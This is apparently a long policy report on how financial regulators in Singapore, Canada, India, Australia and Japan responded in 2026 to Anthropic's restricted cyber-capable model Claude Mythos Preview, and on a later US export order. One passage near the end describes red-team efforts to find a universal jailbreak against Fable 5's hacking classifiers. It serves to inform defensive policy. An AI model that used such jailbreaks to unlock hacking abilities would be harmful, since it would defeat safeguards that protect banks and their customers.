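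On 14 October Anthropic opened an office in Singapore and signed a memorandum of understanding with the ministry. The memorandum covers testing and evaluation but does not give Singapore priority access to models before their commercial release, according to *Anthropic works to bring frontier AI models ‘on soil’ in Singapore* (Young and Yeo, 2026). Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's regional policy head, said any organisation could apply to the company's verification programme for security work (Koh). Singapore thus gained a route to released models that was also open to others, and no public statement shows that it ever tested Mythos Preview.

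Singapore had not received early access even though its sovereign wealth fund, GIC, had led a $30 billion funding round for Anthropic in February. The stake gives the state an interest in the company's success, but Tan had played down Anthropic's model in the May answer.

At home the changes mostly involved cooperation and training. On 28 July, MAS and the banks' association announced a taskforce whose members had been meeting since May. It includes the three big local banks (DBS, OCBC and UOB), the stock exchange and payment companies, according to MAS and ABS (2026). The members are to share experience, try out AI security tools and write guidance for the sector. CSA has also begun technical training for staff who protect critical infrastructure.

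A new national cybersecurity strategy followed on 13 October. The government will expand CSA's command centre and, in 2027, introduce a service that blocks connections to known malware and phishing sites. The service should stop some ordinary crime, but it offers little protection against an attacker who exploits an unknown flaw from an unreported address.

At the launch, the national security minister, K. Shanmugam, defended restrictions on the most powerful tools, although they had denied his own government access. According to AsiaOne's *Govt seeking co-operation with frontier AI firms on transparency and early warning* (2026), he compared the tools to weapons that no one would hand to just anybody. He asked the labs for immediate information about incidents and early warning of threats. Sellitto said the next day that Anthropic would share such information "as quickly as we responsibly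 can", which leaves the timing to the company.

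## Canada and India: what banks were told to do

Canada and India both had large banking systems, and neither country appears to have had access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Canada's bank supervisor referred banks to guidelines it had published between 2022 and 2024 and set no dates. Indian authorities wanted each bank to have a board-approved plan by the end of June. They then published target times for fixing software flaws, the shortest being 12 hours. A bank that installed security updates once a month had reason to change its routine in either country, but only Indian authorities specified how quickly it should fix flaws.

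### Canada: a new threat under old guidelines

The Bank of Canada held its meeting on Friday 10 April, three days after Anthropic's announcement, through the Canadian Financial Sector Resiliency Group, a standing body that it leads. The group's members include the six largest banks, the owner of the Toronto Stock Exchange, the finance department and the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), which supervises banks and insurers. According to a Bloomberg report in The Star, *Bank of Canada, major lenders met on Anthropic AI cyber risk*, executives met to share information, not to respond to an active or imminent attack.

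OSFI told Bloomberg it was raising awareness among banks and assessing the possible effects on the financial system. It planned no short-term changes to its guidelines. That was reasonable three days after the announcement, when outsiders had checked very little. A rule written around Mythos Preview would also soon have been out of date, since Anthropic released a stronger model nine weeks after the announcement.

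Evan Solomon, the AI minister, met Anthropic executives on 14 April and said he left "feeling confident" about the government's protections. *Canada can withstand cybersecurity risks posed by Mythos, Solomon says* (Osman and Hemmadi, 2026) reports that he said he had also felt confident before the meeting, so his confidence reveals little about what he learned there. No Canadian department or company had access to Mythos Preview at that point, and Solomon would not say whether he had asked for it. He cited the abilities of Canada's AI safety institute and its cyber agency, but neither could test the model without access. The British test could not justify his confidence either, because it left open whether the model could break into well-defended systems.

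Before the end of the month, OSFI issued a bulletin to the institutions it supervises. *Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states that Mythos Preview "can identify, chain, and generate vulnerability exploits at machine speed". Chaining vulnerabilities means combining several so that each one opens the way to the next. OSFI presents this as fact, without attributing the claim to Anthropic or adding the "reportedly" that Singapore's cyber agency had used in its own advisory.

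The bulletin cites Britain's evaluation only in the list of links at the end. The evaluation partly supports OSFI's sentence, because the model completed a long chain of steps on a simulated corporate network. But it did so in three of ten attempts, and nobody was defending the network. OSFI mentions neither limit. A bank's risk officer who read the bulletin without following the link would have thought the model more capable than the test showed.

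This probably did little damage, because OSFI's recommendations would make sense even if the model were weaker. OSFI groups them under four headings and ties each group to guidelines that banks already had to follow:

- On governance, boards should get timely information about faster threats, and banks should limit what AI systems can do on their own. OSFI links this to its guidelines on technology risk (B-13) and operational resilience (E-21).
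- On prevention, banks should test and install patches faster, keep an up-to-date list of their technology, and restrict access where they cannot patch at once. Four principles of B-13 apply.
- On detection and response, banks should consider using AI to sort alerts and spot unusual behaviour, and should test their defences against AI-enabled attacks. Two more principles of B-13 apply.
- On resilience, banks should practise recovering from realistic failures and check that their suppliers can cope. This falls under E-21 and the guideline on third parties, B-10.

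OSFI "expects" institutions to meet the principles but says they "can consider" the individual measures. A bank could therefore choose a different measure, as long as it addressed the same problem. This wording let OSFI respond quickly while keeping its promise not to change the guidelines. But OSFI gave no numbers, so a bank and its examiner could disagree in good faith about whether the bank was patching fast enough.

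The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, the national cyber agency, had published guidance on frontier AI in April, and OSFI linked to it. On 24 June the agency issued a public call to action, after a joint statement by the heads of the Five Eyes cyber agencies (United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). It warned that frontier models could in some cases cut the time defenders have to respond from days or weeks to hours. Its advice was mostly standard: patch promptly, connect fewer systems to the internet, replace old software, separate key systems and rehearse the response to an attack.

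In the same statement, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2026) disclosed that it was taking part in Project Glasswing, so Canada had gained some kind of place in the programme in the ten weeks since Solomon's meeting. The agency did not say whether its staff could run Mythos Preview themselves or only received other participants' findings, but its public advice would have been much the same without any access.

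### India: from a minister's warning to a board deadline

India's finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, and its IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, met the country's commercial banks on 23 April. Sitharaman called the threat from the latest AI model "unprecedented", according to the state broadcaster's News On AIR (*Finance Minister Nirmala Sitharaman, IT Minister Ashwini Vaishnaw chair meeting*, 2026). She told banks to hire the best security specialists they could find and to report anything suspicious at once to the authorities, including CERT-In, the national cyber agency. She also asked the banks' trade association to set up a joint system for responding to attacks.

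The broadcaster reported no test or other evidence to support the word "unprecedented". The Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the country's central bank, seems to have taken a milder view. Its preliminary assessment was that Mythos could create risks by speeding up the discovery and exploitation of flaws, according to unnamed sources in Asia Insurance Post's *RBI in talks with global regulators, banks to review Mythos risks* (2026). The sources said regulators elsewhere had reached the same view, but the RBI was consulting those regulators at the time, so their agreement was not independent confirmation.

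Within days, on 26 April, CERT-In issued a high-severity written advisory naming Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5, according to Zee Business' *CERT-In flags ‘high-severity’ AI cyber risks amid Claude Mythos concerns*. It addressed everyone from large companies to individuals. CERT-In told organisations to prepare for several simultaneous attacks, monitor their systems in real time, fix flaws promptly and decide in advance whom to call.

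*Frontier AI Risk Defence* (2026), by the law firm Khaitan & Co, explains that the advisory lacks the statutory force of CERT-In's 2022 Directions. But the firm adds that CERT-In has in the past made organisations show that they had followed relevant advisories when enforcement was in prospect. The firm sells compliance advice, so it has some interest in making the advisory sound weighty, but a bank's lawyers would still be unwise to ignore it.

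The RBI sent its own advisory to all commercial banks on 27 April, and a second one to non-bank payment companies on 1 June. KPMG's *RBI advisory on AI-ACT&RS* (2026) summarises the demands clause by clause. Some concern the bank's own use of AI, such as keeping an inventory of its AI systems and limiting what AI agents can access. Others concern attackers who use AI. Banks were to assess that risk regularly, check and patch critical and exposed systems faster, and know the components of each piece of software. If a bank put off a fix, it had to formally approve and track the delay. KPMG's summary of the patching clause gives no maximum number of days.

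The RBI required banks to complete a gap assessment (a comparison of their defences with what the advisory asked for) and get their boards to approve it. Banks also had to submit a plan with deadlines by the end of June, according to a Business Standard report relayed by Outlook Business. A bank that received the advisory on 27 April had 64 days. If the same date applied to the payment companies, they had 29 days.

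It is harder to say how binding the RBI's April demands were. The RBI chose to issue them as an advisory, although it can write legally binding rules. *Payments Banks* (2026), its cybersecurity Directions for those banks, cites its powers under the Banking Regulation Act and took effect immediately. According to DSCI, an Indian data security body, the parallel Directions for commercial banks require a vulnerability assessment at least every six months and a penetration test, in which testers attack the system, at least once a year for critical customer-facing systems. Still, once a bank's board has sent the RBI a list of weaknesses and dates for fixing them, the RBI can hold the bank to those dates.

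The newsletter All About Fintech (2026) predicted that banks would meet the June deadline with signed documents that showed little about whether they could defend themselves. It recommended that boards ask for test results instead of test plans, and that a named person be responsible for each repair. This is good advice wherever a supervisor asks for a plan.

On 5 June, the RBI's deputy governor, Swaminathan J, said "We remain fully prepared", Asia Insurance Post reported. The deadline was still more than three weeks away, so the RBI could hardly have had a full picture of banks' weaknesses. Later that month, in its half-yearly stability report, the RBI called AI-enabled attacks the most important near-term challenge. It also found that financial firms needed to train staff better and prepare better to preserve digital evidence after an attack, according to Outlook Business.

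The securities regulator, SEBI, issued a circular on 5 May with Mythos in its title. It told the firms it regulates to patch immediately and to use AI tools to look for flaws, according to TaxGuru. SEBI also created a task force, named cyber-suraksha.ai, to coordinate repairs and share information. In a passage quoted by ThePrint, SEBI argued that market participants depend on each other's systems and so needed to coordinate "to prevent a cascading impact". SEBI called the document an advisory but cited its statutory power to protect investors and regulate the market, according to IndiaLaw's *Fortifying the Digital Frontier*, so a broker would have found it difficult to ignore.

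On 25 May CERT-In set out specific timeframes in its 38-page *Blueprint for Reducing Exposure and Defending against AI-Assisted Vulnerabilities Exploitation* (2026). Organisations were to deal with known flaws within 12 hours, "where feasible", if attackers were already using them and they affected a system connected to the internet. The Hacker News (2026) reported that CERT-In was "requiring" this, but CERT-In called the times "indicative", and JSA's *Indian Computer Emergency Response Team issues blueprint for reducing exposure* (2026) treats the document as guidance. Organisations are legally required to report cyber incidents within six hours, but that duty comes from the 2022 Directions and is unrelated to Mythos.

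### Australia: existing rules and a threat of enforcement

Australia's regulators also relied mainly on existing rules but were blunter about the consequences. On 20 April the markets regulator, ASIC, said it was monitoring Mythos and expected the firms it licenses to "be on the front foot", according to The Next Web's *ASIC joins global regulators monitoring Anthropic’s Mythos AI for banking system risks* (2026). Ten days later the prudential regulator, APRA, told banks, insurers and pension funds to patch promptly, without specifying a number of days, and threatened enforcement against firms that managed AI risks poorly. It also criticised boards for relying too much on vendors' presentations and summaries to judge AI risks. ASIC wrote to firms on 8 May that they must not wait for advanced AI tools before improving their defences, according to Ashurst. APRA also asked large lenders to share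 tools and insights with smaller rivals, according to Cyber Daily's *APRA instructs major lenders to share cyber insights* (2026). In June and July the two regulators held nine roundtables with more than 380 organisations. Participants said Anthropic's blog post had been a "crystallising moment" for many boards, according to APRA and ASIC's *Resilience at Frontier AI Speed* (2026). APRA had found slow patching in its review the previous year, but many directors became interested only after the developer's announcement.

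### A bank that patches once a month

Suppose a mid-sized bank installs security updates on one night each month. If a patch comes out the morning after, the bank's systems stay exposed for about 30 days. If patches appear evenly through the month, the average wait is 15 days, and the bank would install 10% of patches (3 days out of 30) within CERT-In's three-day limit.

| Type of flaw | CERT-In's indicative time | Share a monthly round would fix in time |
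|---|---|---|
| Attackers already use it, on internet-facing and most important systems | 12 hours where feasible | about 2% |
| Critical and exposed to the internet | 1 day | about 3% |
| Attackers already use it, on internal systems | 1 day, unless the bank documents other protections | about 3% |
| Critical, on high-value internal systems | 3 days | 10% |
| High severity | 5 days, depending on risk | about 17% |

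A monthly round of patching is too slow to meet CERT-In's 12-hour target for the most urgent flaws, but a bank does not have to install every patch that quickly. It can instead reduce the danger in some other way or remove the exposure. Suppose a supplier releases a patch on Tuesday morning for a remote-access server that criminals are already attacking. The bank could take the server off the internet by Tuesday evening, test the patch on Wednesday and reconnect the server that night. It would have met the target without rushing the patch, though staff would have lost remote access for a day.

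To do this, the bank would need an inventory that shows within hours whether it uses the flawed software. It would also need someone on duty at night and at weekends with the authority to disconnect a system. It could then run an emergency process for urgent flaws and keep the monthly round for minor ones. If no patch exists, CERT-In recommends isolating the system, restricting access, filtering traffic or switching off the affected feature.

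The Indian bank would have two timetables. Its board had to approve the RBI's gap assessment and plan by the end of June. In its roadmap, CERT-In also recommended that an organisation patch its critical and already exploited flaws in the first seven days, set up continuous checks for vulnerabilities by day 30, and stage simulated attacks by day 60. If the bank counted from 25 May, those dates were 1 June, 24 June and 24 July.

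In Canada the same bank would have no set date or number of hours to meet. But OSFI lists "fixed patch cycles" among the traditional methods that make near-simultaneous attacks on many institutions more likely, so the bank would struggle to persuade an examiner that its monthly patching needed no review. It could patch more often, or keep the monthly round and add an emergency process like the one in India. Where it could not patch quickly, it could divide its network so that an intruder in one part could not easily reach the rest. The bank would set its own timetable for these changes until OSFI asked about them.

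A well-run bank might end up with the same emergency process in both countries. The Indian approach is more useful for a badly run bank, because managers cannot easily claim that a month is fast enough when the national cyber agency has published a figure of one day. The Canadian approach suits a bank with unusual systems and good engineers, who may know that a particular patch is dangerous to rush.

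### What faster patching can break

OSFI warned in its bulletin that frequent patching and updates can cause outages. If each of the imaginary bank's monthly patching rounds has a 1% chance of causing a serious outage, the chance of at least one such outage in a year is about 11%. Moving to weekly rounds with the same risk per round raises that chance to about 41%, but cuts the average wait for a patch from 15 days to three and a half.

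The risk per round would probably fall, because a weekly round contains fewer changes and engineers can find the faulty one more easily. To have no more outages than before, the bank would have to cut the risk per round from 1% to about 0.23%. This will be hard if the bank saves time by testing less. OSFI recommends that banks "streamline" testing to support frequent updates, which is sensible if they automate the tests, but skipping some would be risky. It also recommends tested backups and recovery plans, which a bank needs in case a patch goes wrong. CERT-In calls for "controlled" repairs and tells organisations to check that a patch has removed the flaw, but its section on patching does not mention outages.

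All About Fintech points out that many small Indian banks run old systems that the supplier no longer actively supports, or that the banks cannot take offline for an update. Telling banks to patch faster does little for these systems, which they have to isolate or replace. OSFI warned that suppliers might also have trouble keeping their services running during constant repairs, and a faulty update from a shared supplier could disrupt several banks at once. APRA had already found in late 2025 that the volume and speed of AI-assisted software development were straining firms' controls on changes to their systems.

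Repairs also take staff time, and how much depends heavily on who decides which flaws are urgent. Garrity found that Claude rated far more flaws high or critical than the software's maintainers did. A bank that used the model's ratings would have had almost 80% more urgent repairs than one that used the maintainers' ratings. Some of those repairs would have taken engineers away from flaws that attackers were using.

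Evidence of real attacks, rather than a developer's claims, supports the 12-hour target, because the target covers only flaws that attackers are known to be exploiting. A bank should fix those quickly even if Mythos Preview turned out to be no better than older models. The five-day target for all high-severity flaws has weaker support, because many of them never lead to an attack. CERT-In lets organisations adjust that target based on risk, and recommends a scoring system that estimates how likely attackers are to exploit each flaw. A bank that follows that advice could safely leave some high-severity flaws for its next regular round of fixes.

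### Tests on Indian banking software

A bank that buys its main software from a supplier depends on that supplier to fix it. In late May, officials speaking anonymously told Bloomberg that Infosys and Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), two large Indian technology companies, were testing their own software for weaknesses that Mythos might exploit. Infosys hoped to develop patches for Finacle, its widely used banking software, according to Bloomberg Government's *Mythos Risk Prompts India to Test for Financial Software Flaws* (2026).

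Infosys and TCS probably did not have Mythos itself. All About Fintech wrote in June that they were using Claude Opus 4.7, a generally available model, because they could not get Mythos. At a press conference on 5 June, the RBI's deputy governor said that India was still waiting for operational details about access. Free Press Journal reported that Anthropic had by then extended Mythos to selected companies and financial firms in more than 15 further countries, including India. ICAI's *India Accelerates AI-Powered Cybersecurity Strategy* reported that Indian officials also said work was going ahead with alternative models while talks about access continued. The two companies were most likely using a weaker model to look for flaws that Mythos might also find.

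This was still a good use of the time, because an attacker with an ordinary subscription might also find any flaw that Opus 4.7 found in Finacle, and a single patch from Infosys could protect many banks at once. RBI warned in its stability report that shared flaws and dependence on a few providers could turn one firm's problem into a problem for the whole system. But if Opus 4.7, the weaker model, had found nothing, Finacle could still have been vulnerable to Mythos.

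By November, Indian firms faced a more concrete danger. SEBI's *Cyber Suraksha*, the task force's website, lists a CERT-In advisory of 5 November on escalating AI-driven attacks on banks, insurers and other financial firms by a group it calls "CRAFTY FALCON". The title does not identify the AI model the attackers used, so it is not enough to determine whether Sitharaman was right about Mythos in April. Banks that had set up an emergency patching process in the spring were still better placed to respond.

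## Japan: access negotiated through finance ministries

Japan's government, like Singapore's, had no access to Claude Mythos Preview when it first had to respond. On 2 June 2026, eight weeks after Anthropic's announcement, it said it had gained access. The main negotiators were Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, and the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Katayama is also responsible for the Financial Services Agency (FSA), which supervises Japan's banks, insurers and securities firms.

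### What the authorities knew in April

On 24 April Katayama met the governor of the Bank of Japan, the heads of the three megabanks (MUFG, Sumitomo Mitsui and Mizuho) and executives from the Tokyo Stock Exchange. She told reporters afterwards that the threat was "already upon us", according to the Financial Services Agency's *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki, Minister of Finance* (2026). She also said an attack would presumably mean prolonged disruption, but "we do not yet know exactly where or how" it would occur.

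Katayama based her warning on discussions at the G7, the G20 and the IMF, and said the financial industry took the same view. But the megabanks had told her they were still gathering information and were limited in what they could learn on their own. No Japanese authority or bank had run the model, and few foreign governments had, so the agreement among officials and banks added little evidence for her warning.

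Katayama's claims about the consequences of an attack were better supported. Banks depend on each other's systems, payments happen in real time, and almost everyone in Japan has an account, so trouble at one large bank could quickly damage confidence in the others. That was a good reason to prepare even though nobody could estimate how likely an attack was. Katayama also doubted that governments could keep such models restricted, because someone might release an equally capable one for anyone to use, like the free operating system Linux.

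Some Japanese journalists thought the evidence did not justify so much alarm. 須藤 (2026), in *AI「アラート地獄」に落ちるな*, a commentary in the business newspaper Nikkei, wrote that outsiders knew only fragments of what the model could do, and that the unknowns seemed to be feeding the fear. The Nikkei reporter Teraoka (2026), in *Mythos報道の落とし穴*, slides giving his personal views, counted 109 articles tagged "Mythos" by mid-June, compared with 105 about the cyberattack on the retailer Askul and 69 about the one on the brewer Asahi. Both attacks had disrupted deliveries.

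### The working group

At the April meeting Katayama proposed a working group that one might call "a Japanese version of Project Glasswing". The comparison overstated what the group could offer, since Anthropic's programme gave its members a model and the Japanese group had none to give. The group's task was to agree on what the threat was and prepare for it.

The working group first met on 14 May. The Financial Services Agency's *Working Group under the Public-Private Coordination Meeting on Strengthening Cybersecurity Measures* (2026) lists 36 organisations besides the FSA, which acts as secretariat. Only six are individual financial firms: the three megabanks, two internet and convenience-store banks, and the stock exchange's parent company. Twelve are technology suppliers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. The rest are mostly industry associations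 and public bodies, including the Bank of Japan and Japan's AI Safety Institute.

Okasaka's Reuters report *Japan's bank regulator sets up forum to counter Mythos-powered cyber threats* describes the Japanese units of Anthropic and OpenAI as members. The FSA's list names Anthropic's Japanese unit, but for OpenAI it names the parent company, OpenAI Group PBC. Osamu Terai, the chief information security officer of the bank Mizuho, chairs the group. The FSA does not publish the group's discussions because they involve cybersecurity.

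At the first meeting, Anthropic and the launch partners it had chosen (Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft) were the members best placed to know what Mythos Preview could do. The FSA and the banks could question them but could not yet check their answers.

### The request of 22 May

Eight days later the Financial Services Agency (FSA) sent the firms it supervises a list of nine measures. The FSA called the list a request and attached no penalty, though Amari (2026), in *Banks in Japan Turn to AI for Cyberdefense*, calls it an "unprecedented joint emergency directive". According to the FSA, Katayama explained the request that day by saying that AI might find many vulnerabilities in a short time, so software makers might release many patches at once.

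In *Short-Term Measures for Financial Institutions in Response to Changes in Threat* (2026), the Financial Services Agency told banks to prioritize their most important systems, such as internet banking, because they could not quickly hire enough engineers to fix everything. It also told them to close unneeded network connections, remove spare administrator accounts, install overdue patches and replace software that its maker no longer supported.

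Many Japanese banks rely on outside vendors to maintain their systems, and sometimes several banks share a vendor. The FSA therefore asked banks to check that their contracts covered patching at night and on holidays, and that a vendor would have enough staff if many customers needed patches at once. It also warned them not to rely too heavily on the standard severity scores, since attackers increasingly exploit low-scoring flaws.

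The FSA suggested about a month for these preparations, a tighter schedule than Canada's, but it set no target for installing patches like India's 12 hours. Most of the measures were ordinary good practice. 坂本 (2026), in *今話題の Claude Mythos 騒動をまとめる*, a report for the Daiwa Institute of Research, had told companies the day before that they needed to move faster but that the essential defences had not changed.

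The FSA also took the less ordinary step of asking top executives to consider shutting down important services themselves if the risk rose sharply, and to set the criteria and procedures in advance. In June the chair of the banks' association warned that this could mean suspending cash machines and online banking, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan bank lobby warns of potential service disruptions due to AI-enabled cyberattacks* (2026). Japanese banks had long worked on the principle that systems must never stop, but Terai told TBS CROSS DIG with Bloomberg's *「ミュトス」など最先端AIの脅威が迫る* in August that they now had to be willing to stop a service, make it safe and then restart it.

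A shutdown harms customers even if the feared attack never comes. Written criteria for ordering one help, because the executive on duty at 2 a.m. does not have to invent them. To speed up fixes, the FSA also let banks test patches less widely before installing them, but warned that this might cause more system failures.

The FSA reported the British evidence better than several authorities that had more time or better access. It told banks that, according to AISI, nobody had established whether frontier models could successfully attack well-defended systems. Britain's ministers and financial authorities had left out this caveat when they wrote to firms, and so had Canada's bank supervisor.

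### From Bessent's promise to a login

The request went out before Japan had any access to the model. Katayama had dined with Bessent in Tokyo on 11 May and met him formally the next morning. According to the Financial Services Agency's record, she told reporters that the US Treasury had made considerable progress on "protocols" with the leading developers and that Washington was moving towards sharing its information with Japan.

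FStech's *Japan megabanks secure access to Anthropic's restricted AI cybersecurity model* relayed a Nikkei report that the three megabanks expected to get Mythos by the end of May, after undergoing security vetting and signing agreements with Anthropic. On 22 May Katayama confirmed that Bessent had personally promised her access for Japan's government and financial sector within about two weeks. He had then repeated to the prime minister that he intended to provide it as soon as possible.

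OpenAI acted first. According to the Financial Services Agency, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told Katayama on 29 May that certain Japanese financial institutions would get GPT-5.5-Cyber "in coordination with the U.S. government". These institutions were already OpenAI customers. Asked whether this was as significant as getting Mythos, Katayama said that Japan had not had access to frontier AI before, and pointed to the British institute's assessment of GPT-5.5.

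Finance Minister Satsuki Katayama announced access to Mythos Preview at a press conference on 2 June. It began at 10:45 p.m. because Japan had agreed to coordinate its announcement with Anthropic's expansion of Project Glasswing outside the United States. The expansion included Japan's government and "some" financial institutions, as had been agreed "for some time" with the US Treasury. Access took three weeks, rather than the two that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had indicated. According to the Financial Services Agency, Katayama would not name the banks because they were signing private contracts, and she said the Japanese government was paying nothing.

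Anthropic still had to agree, and the banks had to sign its terms. But Katayama called Anthropic private "at least in principle" and suggested that the US government was leading the process. She imagined that Washington had needed difficult discussions about classified information, defence and the Five Eyes countries, which an ordinary software licence would not require.

Most of this account comes from Katayama, who had an interest in showing that her diplomacy worked. Anthropic was also extending access to more than 15 countries at the time, so some Japanese banks might have got the model without her. Events in the following weeks, however, show that the US government had a say in who got access. By 24 June the Mythos service had been suspended in Japan after a US order barred foreign access to Anthropic's newest models, and Bessent told Katayama that the service would be back shortly.

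This made access depend on Japan's relations with Washington as much as on its relations with the developer. Singapore's state investment in Anthropic had not brought it early access, whereas Japan got access after its finance minister met Bessent in person five times. A ministry that obtains a tool through a foreign treasury can also lose it for reasons unrelated to bank security or the developer.

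### Warning, advice and remedy from the same companies

Anthropic's announcement had prompted the working group, the company sat in it, and its model was among the remedies that Japan then sought. OpenAI and Google came to hold a similar mix of roles. In May, Bessent had named three frontier models to Katayama: Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and a forthcoming version of Google's Gemini. By late June, Japan had offers from exactly those three companies.

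On 24 June, 41 days after the group first met, Hiroshi Lockheimer, an executive at Google's parent company Alphabet, visited Katayama and offered the megabanks CodeMender. The tool finds vulnerabilities, writes patches and automates the repair. A security chief from the bank whose president chaired the bankers' association also attended, and "the arrangement was accepted at the meeting", according to the Financial Services Agency. Google planned to release CodeMender generally at the end of July, so the banks gained a head start of about five weeks.

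The argument for including developers in the forum is strong. They know their models best, and a supervisor that refuses to hear them will learn less. Katayama had also pointed out in April that the IT industry would distribute and install the patches, so a plan made without Microsoft or the Japanese vendors might have been impossible to carry out. Masaaki Taira, who leads the ruling party's work on cybersecurity, said "We must involve Big Tech" in Jiji Press's *Japan's Mythos Response "Must Involve Big Tech"* (2026).

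Defenders also need the tools, because a bank that searches its own code by hand is at a serious disadvantage if attackers will soon have a model that finds flaws in hours. Three competing offers are better than one, and Katayama said Japan could now compare them.

The text of the May request is some evidence that the developers did not take over the group. The FSA recommended many steps that need no new product, such as deleting unused accounts, and did not tell any bank to buy a frontier model. It also cited the least flattering finding of the British test. It did suggest cloud-based filters, which Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell, but many companies outside the group sell them too.

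The first objection to this arrangement is its secrecy. Outsiders cannot see which member proposed what, or whether anyone challenged a developer's claim. Officials may also repeat what companies have told them without anyone noticing. On 12 May, for example, Katayama said China could catch up "within six months or a year" and gave no source. 須藤 reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had suggested six to twelve months at a financial industry event a week earlier. Katayama may have reached the figure independently, but a listener could easily have taken it for a government estimate.

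The second problem is that the minister became involved in the sale. A bank's security chief would find it awkward to turn down a product in front of the minister who supervises the bank. Katayama then praised Alphabet's terms at the press conference. She said that source code need not go abroad because Alphabet had data centres in Japan, and that the company would neither store customers' data nor train on it, whereas some other companies' terms allowed temporary storage. This information was useful to banks, but it would have been more convincing from a technical body that had checked all three contracts.

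Developers can also be poor sources about each other. At the end of May a reporter asked Katayama about Anthropic's plan to make technology comparable to Mythos generally available. Anthropic had not notified the Japanese government, so she answered with information from its main competitor, OpenAI. OpenAI had told her that Anthropic probably would not release exactly the same model to everyone. She had not yet asked Anthropic, although it had an office in Japan and a seat in the working group.

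The FSA could have kept most of the benefit at less risk by hearing the developers as witnesses but excluding them from drafting the group's advice. Japan's AI Safety Institute, also a member, could have compared the three products by planting known flaws in a copy of banking software, running each tool on it, and recording the flaws found, the false alarms, the faulty patches and the cost. Banks would then have had better evidence than the sellers' descriptions, and smaller banks could have used it too. No public record shows that the institute ran such a comparison.

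### What Japan found

No public results from Japan's testing of Mythos Preview seem to have appeared by late 2026. When Katayama announced access, she did not know when the work would start, and the suspension followed within about three weeks. The working group keeps its discussions private, and Anthropic's terms restrict what partners can disclose about the model's output, according to The Next Web's *Mythos goes to Tokyo*.

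Banks have good reason not to describe flaws in their systems, but a combined total of the flaws the megabanks had fixed would have revealed very little to attackers. Mozilla published such a count for its own flaws. The most informative Japanese test result on record is instead for GLM-5.3, the Chinese open-weight model, which Japan's AI Safety Institute could run without permission from Anthropic or Bessent.

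The evidence on the FSA's forecast of a wave of patches is better. One large bank installed more patches over the summer than it does in a normal year, according to 北山 (2026), *銀行システム｢停止前夜｣､AIが暴く脆弱性と大量パッチ*, an article in the business magazine Toyo Keizai. The bank moved about 50 employees into its cybersecurity department and brought in outside staff, expanding the team from about 300 people to about 500, but staff still said they were short-handed.

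Entries in the US government's vulnerability database also rose sharply from May. By the end of August, it had published 57,908 entries for 2026, already more than in all of 2025. 北山 links the rise to Mythos, but the data can't confirm this because companies were also using other AI tools to look for flaws. The database also covers software that no bank uses. The cause made little difference to a bank deciding how many engineers it needed. The FSA had predicted the workload correctly, and its advice to check vendors' staffing in May looks like the most valuable part of the request.

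The response was also expensive. In another Toyo Keizai article, *危険すぎるAI｢ミュトス｣登場で金融庁がシステム停止も認める方針転換！*, 髙岡 (2026) reported in July that people estimated countermeasures would cost several hundred billion yen, and that this might push regional banks to merge. The figure is rough, and some of the money would have been spent on overdue repairs anyway. But the burden is likely to be heaviest for small banks, while the largest banks were offered new tools first.

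The megabanks had expected a wave of AI-driven attacks in the autumn, according to Yellow's *Japan's Megabanks Brace For Claude Mythos Cyberattacks This Fall*, which relayed a Nikkei Asia report. On 6 November Japan's government adopted an emergency cybersecurity package after a run of break-ins and leaks of customer data, according to the Financial Services Agency (FSA)'s notice to bank customers, *現下の情勢を踏まえた金融機関利用者へのお願い* (2026). The FSA did not blame AI in the notice. It asked customers not to reuse passwords, to be careful with links in emails, to use phishing-resistant login methods and to report transactions they did not recognise.

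## The US export order of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred foreigners from Anthropic's two newest models, which had launched three days earlier, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone. The order came ten days after Japan announced that it had access to Claude Mythos Preview. Foreign regulators had always needed Anthropic's consent to test its models, and now they also needed the US government's.

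### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a few Project Glasswing partners. Fable 5 was for the general public, so Anthropic added classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking. Less than three months earlier, the company had thought no existing safeguards were good enough for a public release, as Axios pointed out in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

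In April, regulators abroad had needed to check whether a restricted model could really find and exploit serious flaws, but after the June launch they needed to check whether the safeguards on a public model would stop ordinary users from using it to do so. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, Britain's AISI and private testers had attacked those safeguards for thousands of hours in total without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic expected people to find narrower methods, and probably a universal one eventually. For three days, a regulator with an ordinary account could also try Fable 5 for itself.

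### How the order worked

An export control normally stops a company from sending a sensitive product or design abroad without a licence. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, imposed this one through an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence for a particular item. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the letter's two legal grounds. The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a separate regulation that lets the department require a licence when an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

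The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday and gave the company roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It covered foreign nationals everywhere, including those living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models worldwide.

The department had not used its powers in this way before. When an engineer in Toronto sends a question to Fable 5 on a server in Virginia, the model's weights stay on the server and only the answer crosses the border. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had not treated this kind of remote software use as an export. Congress was still considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. Mayer Brown also found no precedent for using a regulation about particular countries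 to require a licence for every foreigner in the world.

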